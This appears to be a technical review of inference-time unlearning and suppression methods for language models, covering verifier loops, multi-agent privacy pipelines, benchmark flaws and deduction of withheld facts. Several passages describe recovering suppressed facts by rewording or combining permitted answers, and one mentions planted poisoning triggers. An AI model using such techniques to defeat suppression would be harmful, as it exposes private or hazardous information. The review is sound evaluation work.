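*Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that has a model revise answers a verifier rejects. The model is told to answer a question without revealing anything about a named target. The verifier then scores the answer from 0 to 10 and explains the score. If the score reaches a threshold, which was 9 in the calibration tests, the user gets the answer. Otherwise the model receives all its earlier answers with the verifier's criticisms and writes a new one. Like ALU and AegisLLM, the system suppresses information without changing the model's weights.

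In one of the paper's examples, J. K. Rowling is the target and the user asks for the title of her first novel for adults. The model first gives the title, *The Casual Vacancy*, and on the second attempt declines to answer. A question about when the first Harry Potter book came out takes 21 rounds. The first answer gives the exact day in June 1997, and the second gives only the year. The verifier finally accepts a much vaguer but still true answer, that the first part of a popular fantasy series for young readers appeared in the latter half of the 1990s.

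Some questions might take hundreds of rounds, so the operator needs to set a limit. If the system reaches the limit without an accepted answer, it sends the highest-scoring answer, so the user can receive one that the verifier has rejected.

### Choosing the limit

A low limit on the number of rounds saves computing power but lets more rejected answers through. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past results to give guarantees about new cases, provides a rule for choosing the limit. The operator runs the loop on each of m calibration questions until the verifier accepts an answer, and records the numbers of rounds, T₁ to Tₘ. A new question would need an unknown number of rounds, Tₘ₊₁.

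The rule relies on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the m + 1 questions were equally likely to arrive in any order. This holds if they are all random draws from the same traffic.

Now sort all m + 1 round counts from smallest to largest, and suppose for the moment that no two are equal. Exchangeability makes the new question equally likely to occupy any of the m + 1 places, so it is among the k lowest with probability k/(m + 1). If it is, at most k − 1 of the calibration counts lie below it, and its own count cannot exceed the kth smallest calibration count. The reverse also holds, which gives

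P(Tₘ₊₁ ≤ kth smallest of T₁, …, Tₘ) = k/(m + 1)

If the operator can tolerate failure on a share α of questions, k/(m + 1) has to be at least 1 − α. The smallest k that achieves this is (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

With 99 calibration questions and a 5% error rate, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95. The operator sorts the 99 round counts and takes the 95th smallest. If that count is 40, the limit is 40 rounds, and the verifier will accept an answer to a new question within 40 rounds with a probability of at least 95%.

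Round counts are whole numbers, so ties are common. Breaking them at random keeps the argument valid. A new question that ties with the limit still finishes in time, so ties can only raise the probability above k/(m + 1).

The paper's own theorem also concludes that the verifier accepts the final answer with a probability of at least 1 − α, and its proof likewise ranks the new question among the calibration questions. The theorem assumes that all the questions are independent draws from one distribution, which is slightly more than the argument needs. The paper's formula for the limit differs slightly from the standard one, but it gives the same round count unless α is smaller than 1/(m + 1). With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.005, for example, k would be 100, but there are only 99 counts. The paper's formula would return the largest of them, which guarantees only 99% instead of the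 required 99.5%.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee concerns acceptance by the verifier. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues treat this as equivalent to an answer that reveals nothing, which is true only if the verifier makes no mistakes. They also prove a version for an imperfect verifier. If its decision to accept or reject is wrong with probability ε, and these errors are independent of the answer, the final answer is truly acceptable with a probability of at least

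(1 − α)(1 − ε)

With α and ε both at 0.1, this is 81%. The operator can compensate for a small ε by choosing a stricter α, but if ε is as large as the total error the operator can tolerate, no limit on the number of rounds will keep the error within that tolerance.

The assumption that errors are independent of the answer is doubtful, because the loop repeats until the verifier accepts an answer. Suppose the model leaks the target in every answer and the verifier misses 2% of these leaks, independently each time. The chance that it has accepted a leak after 20 rounds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Verifier errors are therefore most likely to matter on the questions where the model performs worst. An operator would have to measure ε on the output of the whole loop, since testing single answers would underestimate it.

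The guarantee is also an average over questions. If one question in 20 concerned the woman and the system failed on all of them, it could still meet a 95% guarantee by succeeding on all the rest. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration questions, the true acceptance rate is typically about two percentage points above or below 95%, depending on which questions the operator drew.

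A procedure in the paper's appendix reduces this dependence on luck. The operator tries several limits, tests for each whether the true acceptance rate could be below the target, and uses the smallest limit that passes. Certifying a 90% rate with 95% confidence takes at least 150 calibration questions with the inequality the paper suggests for this test, even if the verifier accepts an answer to every one. An exact binomial test could do it with 29. The appendix uses α for the desired acceptance rate, but the main text uses it for the error rate, so anyone who carries over α = 0.1 would certify a rate of only 10%.

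The guarantee applies only if new questions resemble the calibration questions. A user who searches for questions that the system handles badly breaks this assumption, and so does an operator who adds a celebrity to a list of little-known people. ALU can accept a new name in seconds, but here the operator might have to recalibrate before the guarantee applied.

Perhaps the most serious limitation is that the guarantee does not require a useful answer. The verifier is instructed to give full marks to answers that reveal nothing, and its instructions explicitly allow refusals. A system that replied "I can't help with that" to every question about a target would therefore meet any guarantee in the first round. An operator who mainly wants to prevent leaks could return a fixed refusal, instead of the best rejected answer, when the rounds run out. The remaining leaks would then come from the verifier's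 mistakes, and α would limit the share of questions that end in the fixed refusal.

### Tests with Gemma models

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on two of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, with 12 billion and 27 billion parameters, and used Gemini 3 Pro as the verifier. Besides WPU and WMDP, they used RWKU, a set of questions about 200 famous people at three levels of difficulty. They set aside 10% of each data set for calibration and aimed for a 90% acceptance rate. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the smaller model.

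| Questions | Limit on rounds | Average rounds | Accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, level 1 | 47 / 55 | 10.2 / 9.2 | 96.4% / 92.9% |
| RWKU, level 2 | 75 / 74 | 12.6 / 19.9 | 88.9% / 89.6% |
| RWKU, level 3 | 57 / 60 | 12.8 / 13.2 | 91.9% / 90.7% |
| WPU | 41 / 53 | 10.6 / 11.5 | 89.5% / 88.0% |
| WMDP, biology | 43 / 13 | 10.6 / 5.3 | 94.1% / 91.7% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 27 / 14 | 5.4 / 3.4 | 88.5% / 80.7% |
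| WMDP, cybersecurity | 100 / 16 | 15.5 / 4.3 | 89.6% / 91.1% |

Half of the 14 acceptance rates fall below 90%, most of them only slightly. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees 90% on average over calibration sets. The rate on chemistry is much lower, at 80.7%, but that part of WMDP has only about 400 questions, so the calibration set had about 40. A rate several points off the target is unsurprising with so few. The test used the whole of each data set, including the calibration questions, which makes the rates look slightly closer to 90% than they would on new questions alone.

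Each round takes one call to the model and one to the verifier, so an average WPU question takes more than 20 calls, compared with nine for an ALU answer that mentions one target. The prompt also grows with every rejected answer. The instructions name a single target in advance, so an operator with a long list of targets would need a further step to decide which one, if any, a question concerns.

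The paper reports large improvements in suppression and little damage to other answers. It says the method reduces errors by up to 93%, but its summary gives this figure relative to the best earlier methods, while its conclusion gives it relative to the unprotected model, which is much easier to beat. On WPU, the paper reports an improvement of up to about 46% over the best competing method.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compared their conformal system, which could make up to 100 attempts, with gradient ascent, NPO and a method that generates ten answers and picks the one with the highest score. They call their system the first inference-time approach to unlearning, to the best of their knowledge, but Thaker and colleagues' filters, ALU and AegisLLM all came earlier. The comparison included none of these earlier methods, so it does not show whether 20 calls work better than one filter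 and a refusal.

Two features of the tests favour the system. Gemini 3 Pro both decided which answers to accept and scored the results on RWKU and WPU, so an answer containing a clue it missed would have counted as a success. The verifier's prompt also included the correct answer to each question. The operator of a public chatbot would not have the correct answer to every question someone might ask about the woman. It could give the verifier a file of her details, but would then have to store everything she wants kept out of answers.

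Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also simulated a worse verifier by reversing some of its decisions at random. With 10% of decisions reversed, the share of acceptable answers stayed above the bound from their theorem, and the number of rounds grew roughly in line with the error rate. But random reversals don't depend on the answers, so the experiment does not test what happens when a verifier repeatedly misses the same kind of clue, as real verifiers are more likely to do.

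### Judging a disclosure by who will read it

AegisLLM and the conformal system treat a disclosure the same way regardless of who receives it. But a patient's diagnosis belongs in a letter to her doctor, not in one to an advertiser. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on what it is, whom it concerns, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms.

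*1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that judges disclosure in this way. In the main test, three people at a meeting discuss ordinary business and a secret about a colleague, such as a surprise party. The colleague joins later, and a model has to write a summary for everyone who attended. The summary should include the business and leave out the secret. The secret is in the meeting transcript, not the model's weights, so there is nothing to unlearn, but the pipeline's task is much the same as a sanitiser's.

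An extractor lists the events in the transcript with the time, place and people involved. A checker decides which events are private. It gives an executor either the public events alone or all the events with the private ones labelled, and the executor writes the summary. Unlike in AegisLLM, the checker's verdict is never sent back to an earlier agent.

Li and colleagues compared this with a single model that had to do everything at once, and with a single model instructed to work through the same three steps before writing. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of summaries that leaked the secret, the percentage that omitted public information, and the percentage that did either.

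| System | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 23.0 / 12.0 / 26.3 | 29.5 / 23.5 / 48.5 |
| One model, step by step | 2.0 / 32.5 / 34.0 | 3.0 / 27.5 / 29.5 |
| Three agents, private events labelled | 5.0 / 20.0 / 24.5 | 24.0 / 23.5 / 42.0 |
| Three agents, public events only | 15.0 / 9.0 / 23.5 | 3.0 / 19.5 / 20.5 |
| Three agents, private events labelled, executor has no transcript | 8.5 / 10.0 / 17.5 | 13.0 / 23.5 / 31.5 |

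The paper's headline result for GPT-4o is a fall in leaks from 23% to 5%. But the same version omitted public information in 20% of summaries, up from 12%, so the share with either fault hardly changed. Withholding the transcript from the executor gave GPT-4o its best overall result, 17.5%. Li and colleagues chose that version from eight using the same test data, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it should. Llama's improvement, from 48.5% to 20.5%, is too large to be explained by that selection.

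Almost none of the pipelines leaked less than a single model working step by step, so separate agents are not necessary to keep the secret. Their summaries do seem to omit less of the ordinary business, but the margins of error on the omission rates are wide, around seven or eight percentage points for Llama.

The best way to pass on the checker's verdict depends on the model. Llama leaked the secret in 24% of summaries when it received the private events with labels, and in 3% when it received only the public events. GPT-4o did better with the labelled private events, leaking the secret in 5% of summaries, compared with 15% when it received only the public events. A significance test elsewhere in the paper reports the GPT-4o difference with the opposite sign, probably because someone swapped the names of the two conditions, so the GPT-4o result is less certain than Llama's.

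Li and colleagues also traced which agent removed the secret when an earlier agent had let it through. In the version that passes on only public events, the checker made an average of 72% of these corrections across six models, and the executor made the rest. The executor can do this because it has its own instruction to leave out private information, whatever the checker decided. In ALU, by contrast, nothing examines a draft again after AuditErase has passed it.

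The approach also worked on PrivacyLens, a test in which a model has access to someone's files and carries out tasks such as writing an email. The share of GPT-4.1's actions that kept sensitive information private rose from 71.2% to 89.7%. For Llama 3.1 70B it rose from 68.8% to 80.1%, while the average helpfulness score fell only from 2.57 to 2.51 out of 3. OpenAI's o3 kept information private in more than 92% of its actions, but its helpfulness score was below 1.6.

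Li and colleagues acknowledge that running several agents in sequence may be too slow for live use, and that developers have to write the checker's privacy rules by hand for each field, such as medicine or law. Context is easier to judge in a meeting, where the system has a list of the summary's recipients. A public chatbot usually has no reliable way to tell whether a question about the woman comes from a colleague, a neighbour or a stalker, so its operator would have to write one rule that suits all three.

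## What the benchmark scores measure

ALU and AegisLLM also have impressive results on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Both pipelines lower the score of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to within about two points of the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had lost the knowledge might score about the same, but so would a program that picked answers at random.

### Filtering the question

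An output filter cannot screen answers to WMDP questions because each answer is a single letter, such as "C", which looks the same whether the question was dangerous or harmless. Thaker and colleagues therefore applied their filter to the question. They prompted Llama-2-7B to judge whether the question would be appropriate for a general college exam in biology or computer science. If the filter returned "no", the system instructed the main model to give a random incorrect answer. This check alone would have flagged every question about law or history, so an earlier check let through anything unrelated to biology or computer science.

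The filter only partly worked. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 47.5% on biology, from 45.8% to 35.3% on chemistry and from 44.0% to 37.4% on cybersecurity. RMU, a method that alters the model's weights, lowered accuracy to 31.2% on biology and 28.2% on cybersecurity but left it unchanged on chemistry. The filter reduced accuracy less than RMU did on related subjects. On MMLU's virology questions, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 48.2% with the filter and to 25.9% with RMU. But the filter had a larger effect on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, where the score fell from 7.33 to 6.48 with the filter and to 7.10 with RMU.

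The filter's instruction does not mention weapons or danger. Thaker and colleagues explain that the filter works because the WMDP questions are at expert level and the MMLU questions are not. A harmless but advanced question from a virologist would probably trigger it.

Telling the model to answer incorrectly also makes 25% the wrong score to aim for. A model that always obeyed would get every flagged question wrong, and it would need to know the right answers to avoid them reliably. The instruction also makes it hard to infer how many questions the filter flagged. Flagging about 25% of the biology questions would explain the fall in accuracy if the model always obeyed, but the filter would have had to flag about 42% if the model picked letters at random.

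### Picking an option at random

When ALU and AegisLLM flag a multiple-choice question, they simply pick a random option. In ALU, once AuditErase finds a target, a separate agent makes the pick, and the system skips the rewrites, the critic and the composer. Sanyal and Mandal call this a minor modification, which they made because ALU was not designed for such tests. In AegisLLM, the deflector uses a random-number generator. Both systems therefore score about 25% on flagged questions, whether or not the model could answer them correctly.

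The table shows accuracy before and after protection. The unprotected scores differ even between the two systems that use Llama 3 8B, so each system's protected score is best compared with its own unprotected score.

| System | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question filter | 63.7% → 47.5% | 45.8% → 35.3% | 44.0% → 37.4% | 58.1% → 56.6% |
| ALU | 64.6% → 26.3% | 48.6% → 25.1% | 43.2% → 24.8% | 58.9% → 57.6% |
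| AegisLLM | 70.8% → 25.4% | 51.0% → 27.2% | 47.2% → 24.4% | 63.1% → 58.4% |

AegisLLM's scores can be predicted from the share of questions it flags. Let f be that share and b the unprotected model's accuracy. If the flagged questions are about as hard as the rest, then

expected score = f × 25% + (1 − f) × b

Cai and colleagues report that the tuned system flagged 97.4% of the cybersecurity questions and that the unprotected model answered 47.2% of all the questions correctly. If flagged questions get random picks, which are right 25% of the time, the expected score is 0.974 × 25% + 0.026 × 47.2%, or 25.6%. The paper reports 24.6% in the table of flag rates and 24.4% in another. Random picks on about 2,000 questions typically land about one percentage point from the expected score, so both figures are consistent with this estimate.

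The formula also works for the other subjects and for the system before tuning.

| Subject | Flagged before tuning | Expected / reported score | Flagged after tuning | Expected / reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.1% | 32.3% / 31.7% | 97.4% | 25.6% / 24.6% |
| Biology | 87.6% | 30.7% / 32.0% | 99.1% | 25.4% / 26.3% |
| Chemistry | 67.4% | 33.5% / 35.8% | 97.3% | 25.7% / 27.2% |

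The largest gap is 2.3 points, on chemistry, which has only about 400 questions. The accuracy score therefore provides almost no information beyond the flag rate, and it is harder to interpret. Before tuning, AegisLLM sent about a third of the cybersecurity questions to the unprotected model, yet it scored 31.7%, less than seven points above guessing, so someone who saw only the score might conclude that the system had suppressed nearly everything.

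Tuning made Qwen2.5 72B worse at spotting biology questions, which allows a further check. Its flag rate on them fell from 97.1% to 92.8%, and its accuracy rose from 25.2% to 29.2%, as expected.

By the formula, ALU's biology score of 26.3% implies that AuditErase flagged roughly 97% of the questions. That is a good result for detection, but it provides no evidence about the rewriting, which never ran.

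### The cost on ordinary questions

Cai and colleagues tested AegisLLM on WMDP and MMLU, the same two benchmarks that supplied the questions for tuning its orchestrator. The WMDP tuning questions make up about 1.4% of that benchmark, so memorising them could have raised the flag rate by at most 1.4 points. Learning the style of WMDP questions could have raised it further without helping with real users' questions.

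With Llama 3 8B, tuning also raised the share of MMLU questions that the system flagged from 5.4% to 8.3%, so about one in twelve of these general-knowledge questions got a random answer. MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, from 59.8% to 58.4%, partly because a random pick is right a quarter of the time and partly because the model would have got many of the flagged questions wrong anyway. In ordinary use the deflector would refuse all the flagged questions, so the drop in accuracy understates how many more questions would go unanswered.

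If one question in 1,000 concerned a forbidden subject, a system with these flag rates would wrongly block about 85 questions for every one it rightly blocked. Ordinary conversation contains fewer questions that resemble WMDP than MMLU does, so the real ratio should be lower. Flag rates also depend on the model, and the tuned version of Qwen2.5 72B flagged only 1.4% of MMLU questions.

Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate damage as well as hide it. When Thaker and colleagues instructed Llama-2-7B to forget Harry Potter, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-option test of common sense, fell from 57.7% to 18.9%. That is below the roughly 25% that a model with no common sense would score by guessing. The same prompt slightly improved its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. Thaker and colleagues suspect that such models are very sensitive to how a question is worded,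 which would make the HellaSwag score a poor measure of what the model knows.

### TOFU and the truth ratio

TOFU asks for free-text answers, which an output filter can check. Keyword matching did so well on TOFU that Thaker and colleagues want test sets to have more connections between items, so that separating target questions from the rest is not trivial. For example, the answer to a question about one author could involve another author on the filter's list. They also argue that a measure of unlearning should give meaningful results for very simple filters, and TOFU's truth ratio does not.

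The truth ratio compares how likely a model is to give wrong and right answers to a question. For each question q, the test set supplies a reworded correct answer, c, and several wrong ones, w. P(a|q) is the probability that the model gives answer a, and |a| is the number of tokens in that answer. The ratio is

R = average over w of P(w|q)^(1/|w|) / P(c|q)^(1/|c|)

The exponents stop long answers from looking unlikely just because they are long. If a model gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.001, but the tenth root of that is 0.5.

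Suppose a model retains information about an author and assigns the correct answer 0.6 on this scale and the wrong answers 0.2 on average. R is then 0.33. A model never trained on text about the author should score the answers more evenly, so its ratio should be closer to 1. For questions about targets, a higher ratio therefore suggests that the model retains less information about them.

A system with a keyword filter can never send an answer that contains a listed name, so the probability of any such answer is zero. Most of TOFU's reworded correct answers contain the author's name, which puts a zero in the denominator and leaves the ratio undefined. An experimenter could calculate the ratio from the model underneath the filter, but the result would be the same as if there were no filter.

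Thaker and colleagues suggest asking the system to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer and measuring how often it chooses correctly. This would produce a score for any filter. It could also show that the model still has the knowledge, since a keyword filter that reads only the output would not block a one-letter answer.

### Comparing a filter with a retrained model

In its original form, TOFU does more than reward high truth ratios. Maini and colleagues calculate the ratio for every target question, both for the altered model and for a model that never saw the target authors. They then use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the two sets of ratios. Let F₁(r) be the share of the altered model's ratios that are at most r, and F₂(r) the same share for the retrained model. The test looks for the largest gap between them:

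D = max over r of |F₁(r) − F₂(r)|

With 40 questions about two target authors, a gap has to exceed about 0.30 to be significant at the usual 5% level. With 400 questions about twenty authors, a gap of about 0.10 is enough. The same small gap from the retrained model can therefore pass on the shortest list and fail on the longest.

Even without the ratios, the answers would reveal a filter, because it refuses questions that a retrained model would usually answer with a guess. The more reliably the filter refuses, the easier it is to detect. Suppose a retrained model declines 5% of questions about the targets and a filtered system declines 95%. The filtered system is then 19³, or about 6,900, times as likely to refuse three questions in a row.

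### Why refusals score so well

Researchers who leave out the retrained model often judge success by word overlap with the correct answer, using ROUGE-L. On questions about targets, they treat lower overlap as better. If the correct answer is "She was born in Lyon", a retrained model might guess "She was born in Nantes", which shares four of the five words and scores 0.8, even though the model has no information about the woman. The refusal "I can't help with that" shares no words and gets the best possible score, 0.

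The F-score in the ALU paper, which combines low overlap on targets with high overlap on everything else, has the same bias. In the test with ten TOFU authors, a model retrained without the target data had an overlap of about 0.39 on target questions. If it matched the unprotected model's 0.98 on the other questions, its F-score would be 2 × 0.61 × 0.98 / 1.59, or about 0.75. With twenty target authors, ALU scored 0.850 and preference optimisation 0.836. The retrained model would therefore probably rank below two systems that mostly decline to answer. Sanyal and Mandal's results for twenty authors do not include a retrained model, so this problem is easy to miss.

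Word overlap also penalises good rewriting. ALU's answer about gunpowder replaced sulphur with "some other element", but it still shares four of the five words in the reference answer, so it scores 0.8 and is treated as mostly a leak.

Yet Sanyal and Mandal report that ALU cut the overlap on free-text answers to WMDP's chemistry questions from 1.000 to 0.000 with Llama 3 8B. They had trained their models on WMDP, which helps explain the perfect starting score. The final score of zero is hard to reconcile with useful rewriting, because in a test of about 400 questions, a single answer like the one about gunpowder would raise the average to 0.002. For nearly every question, ALU must have either refused or given an answer that shared almost no words with the reference.

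For comparison, the guardrail prompt left an overlap of 0.225 on the chemistry questions and ICUL left 0.460. On questions that the systems should still have answered, ALU scored 0.655 and the guardrail prompt 0.644. ALU therefore suppressed far more than the guardrail prompt, with no visible loss on the questions it should have answered. These figures support ALU as a way to block answers, which is a more modest claim than the ALU paper makes for fine-grained rewriting.

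### What four test sets can establish

Yoon and colleagues examined how several popular test sets define success. One, MUSE, scores a method on six criteria. For privacy, it uses membership inference, an attack used to infer whether a particular text was in the training data, and compares the result with a retrained model's. For memorised wording and facts, it simply treats lower overlap as better.

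| Test set | Uses a retrained model? | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Yes, in its original form | Truth ratios resemble the retrained model's |
| MUSE | For privacy, but not for its memorisation scores | Similar results under membership inference, and low overlap |
| RWKU | No | The system withholds facts under many kinds of questioning |
| WMDP | No | Accuracy on hazardous subjects falls |

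WMDP could not easily use a retrained model because it does not specify which training documents a developer should delete. Its questions also cover knowledge that is close to dangerous information, and some of that knowledge appears in ordinary textbooks. A model trained without the dangerous documents could probably answer some of the questions, so even successful removal might leave a score well above 25%.

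TOFU is the best of the four for testing removal, but only if researchers use the whole test. Yoon and colleagues point out that several later papers kept the questions and dropped the retrained model. Those papers can show that a system no longer gives the expected answers, but they can't show why.

### Should suppression count as unlearning?

Yoon and colleagues think the confusion about scores starts with the term "machine unlearning". They would reserve it for removal and give other methods names that describe what they do, such as suppression, refusal training or knowledge editing, in which a developer replaces one fact in the model with another. They object that researchers often promise to delete data and then offer low overlap as evidence, when a model can produce low overlap just by refusing to answer.

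Their strongest example concerns skills, where no single answer reveals what the model has learned. Suppose a company trains a model on another developer's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. If the company later blocks answers to those problems, the model will pass a test that asks only about them, but it will still be better at other mathematics problems because of data the company should not have used. A model retrained without those solutions would lose that advantage, unless it had learned the same skill from other data.

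The same reasoning applies to poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents that make a model misbehave when a certain trigger appears. Blocking the planted text doesn't stop the trigger from working. Yoon and colleagues cite research in which several methods that change the model's weights also failed to remove this behaviour.

Thaker and colleagues argue that the distribution of outputs is what matters for users who see only a model's answers, and that a filter can protect the data in those outputs as well as fine-tuning can. They add that researchers have also recovered supposedly forgotten material from fine-tuned models, so nobody has established that changing the weights is more robust. An operator protecting the woman's birthplace would need a better reason to prefer fine-tuning than the fact that it changes the weights.

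Yoon and colleagues accept much of this, including that withholding an answer is often all an operator needs. But a filter that refuses does not behave like a retrained model, so Thaker and colleagues' argument is a good one for suppression being enough in some cases, but a weak one for suppression being the same as removal. The mathematics example further weakens the case that they are the same, because the improved answers to other problems are also outputs that users can see.

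A practical objection to the strict definition is that retraining a very large model costs too much to be a routine test. Yoon and colleagues reply that researchers can use a substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a version saved before the disputed data was added, as long as they state its limits. Another objection is that a retrained model may invent facts about the woman, which could be worse for her than a refusal. Yoon and colleagues accept this too, but regard it as a reason to choose a different goal and give it a different name.

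A compromise would be to keep the word "unlearning" and add a qualifier, as in "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues would accept this if each label came with its own standard of evidence. The standard of evidence matters more than the label, because a reader who accepts calling ALU "unlearning" still cannot judge a claim of removal from an overlap score.

### A fair test of a filter

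A filter meant only to suppress information need not resemble a retrained model, so a fair test can omit that comparison. The test should report two rates separately: the share of target questions whose answers leak, and the share of other questions whose answers the filter wrongly blocks or alters. An average of the two, or an accuracy score that includes random guesses, hides what an operator most needs to know. If the test must use multiple-choice questions, it should report the flag rate alongside the accuracy.

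The questions should call for written answers, and many should avoid naming the target. Yoon and colleagues note that rewording a question, translating it or combining it with another is often enough to bring back suppressed material. Combined questions test for both leaks and excessive withholding. If someone asks where the woman was born and what the capital of Norway is, a good system withholds the first answer and gives the second. A fixed refusal would prevent the leak but also withhold Oslo, and should be marked down for that.

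Every test should include crude systems for comparison, such as keyword matching and a program that refuses everything. If keyword matching does as well as a pipeline of nine model calls, the questions are too easy to justify the pipeline. For systems that rewrite answers, subject experts should check a sample of the rewrites for invented details, because word overlap cannot distinguish a careful omission from a leak. The results should cover every run, because users do not get the best of several attempts.

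The test also has to be large enough. A tester needs 299 target questions with no leaks to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% leak. TOFU's shortest list has 40. To show with the same confidence that a filter wrongly blocks fewer than one ordinary question in 1,000, the tester needs 2,995 ordinary questions with no errors. These should come from real conversations rather than exams, and public collections such as WildChat contain far more than that number.

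## What can be worked out from permitted answers and refusals

A filter could pass a test of 299 target questions without a leak and still let people find out what it withholds, because the test scores each answer alone and readers can combine answers. Suppose the operator has listed the woman's birthplace as a target. The chatbot mentions in one answer that she has a twin brother, and in another that he was born in Lyon. The filter passes both answers because neither states where she was born, but anyone who reads both can work it out.

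### Facts that follow from other facts

Permitted facts can entail a withheld one, which means that it has to be true if they are. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied this problem with invented families. In their main example, the target is the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. A model that no longer states this may still state that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, which entails the target fact.

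Wu and colleagues call unlearning superficial if it removes the target but leaves facts from which someone can deduce it, and deep if nobody can. Let K be the set of facts the model knows and R a set of rules, such as "if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y". The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains K and everything that follows from it by applying the rules as often as necessary. If a method removes the set of facts U, it deeply unlearns the target k when

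k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K \ U is what remains of K after the removal. The definition also works for a filter, with U as the set of facts that the filter withholds. U is minimal if removing any smaller part of it would leave k deducible. A target can have many minimal sets, and for more than half of the facts in their data, Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17.

These sets grow quickly with the size of the family. Suppose Camila and Xavier have four children, including Wyatt, and that for any three relatives, a reader who knows two of the links between them can deduce the third. The reader can then deduce the target if any chain of links connects Wyatt to Camila. To break every chain by withholding the fewest links, the operator has to cut either Wyatt or Camila off from the other five members of the family, which means withholding five links. Users can ask about each link in both directions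 ("Who is Wyatt's father?" and "Who are Xavier's children?"), so the operator has to withhold ten facts to protect one. If the operator cuts off Wyatt, the chatbot can no longer name his father or any of his siblings. In Wu and colleagues' data, a single target can require removing more than ten facts.

Their data set contains 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people, with 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. They trained four models on these facts and applied four unlearning methods to 55 targets, one at a time. Recall was the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gave the highest share. Accuracy was the share of the facts outside that set that the model retained.

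No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any of the models. The best accuracy at a recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, for gradient ascent on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Since the data set has 700 facts, this means losing roughly 160 others to protect one. Many of the lost facts were closely related to the target. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent at that level of recall kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

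A recall of 0.8 is also a lenient standard. If a method removes eight facts from a minimal set of ten and nothing else, a reader can still deduce the target.

### The price of withholding supporting facts

These experiments date from 2024, and the largest model had eight billion parameters. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, with facts from the Harry Potter books. For example, Ron and Ginny Weasley can be inferred to be siblings because both are children of Arthur and Molly.

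Their system searches the model for chains of facts that support a target and discards chains that do not imply it. It then chooses a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight that includes at least one from every chain. If the only chains were one through Arthur and one through Molly, withholding the names of Ginny's parents would break both, and the model could still name Ron's. Each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, so the system tends to remove facts in which the model has less confidence. An operator might prefer to base the weights on how often users ask about each fact.

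Wang and colleagues compared three lists of facts to remove: the 100 targets alone, the targets plus every supporting fact the search found, and the targets plus only the minimum cut. The table averages their results over five methods that change the model's weights. The first number in each cell measures how much the method weakened the supporting chains, from 0 for no effect to 1 for complete success. The second is the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

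| Facts to remove | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.41 / 0.92 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 / 0.67 | 0.80 / 0.39 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.92 / 0.79 | 0.63 / 0.90 |

Removing all the supporting facts prevented deduction most effectively but also did the most damage to nearby facts. With two of the five methods, Gemma no longer gave its original answer for any nearby fact. The MMLU test of general knowledge would not have revealed this damage, because Gemma's score fell only from 76% to about 73%, although its score on a reasoning test dropped to zero. Removing only the minimum cut avoided most of the damage but left more of the chains usable, especially on Gemma.

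The damage is greater than the second number shows because that number excludes the supporting facts themselves. If the system removes the names of Ginny's parents to hide her relationship to Ron, the number does not include that loss, even though a user who asks who her parents are gets no answer.

Neither study tested an output filter. A filter can withhold a listed fact without affecting related facts, so most of the loss would come from withholding the supporting facts as well. But a filter that blocks only the target would leave every supporting chain intact and score 0 on the first measure. Changing Qwen's weights to remove only the targets scored 0.76, apparently because the damage spread to related facts.

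The operator also has to find the supporting facts. On Gemma, Wang and colleagues' search found 1,376 valid chains and none for 7% of the targets, whereas a search of a reference graph built from the novels found 2,794. An operator protecting a real person has no equivalent of the novels to check the results against. On Qwen, the average score for weakening chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, which Wang and colleagues suggest may partly reflect poorer coverage of the additional targets' chains.

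### Conclusions that are only probable

Wu and colleagues treat every deduction as certain, but many real deductions are good guesses. For example, Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. The rules also leave out a pattern in the data set, where children usually have the same birthplace as a parent. Because the rules cover only family relationships, guessing someone's birthplace from their mother's does not count as deducing it.

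Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, measure how strongly the facts a model retains support a guess at a target fact it was meant to forget. For example, someone might infer that a person runs a company from reports that they oversee its operations, attend board meetings and sign executive decisions, though each report alone is weak evidence. Wei and colleagues collect the related facts that the model still holds and its confidence in each, then have a strong language model score how well they support the target. Unlearning counts as successful if the score is no higher than a chosen limit γ. They found that the usual tests overestimate forgetting, and that even related facts in which the model had little confidence could help reveal a target.

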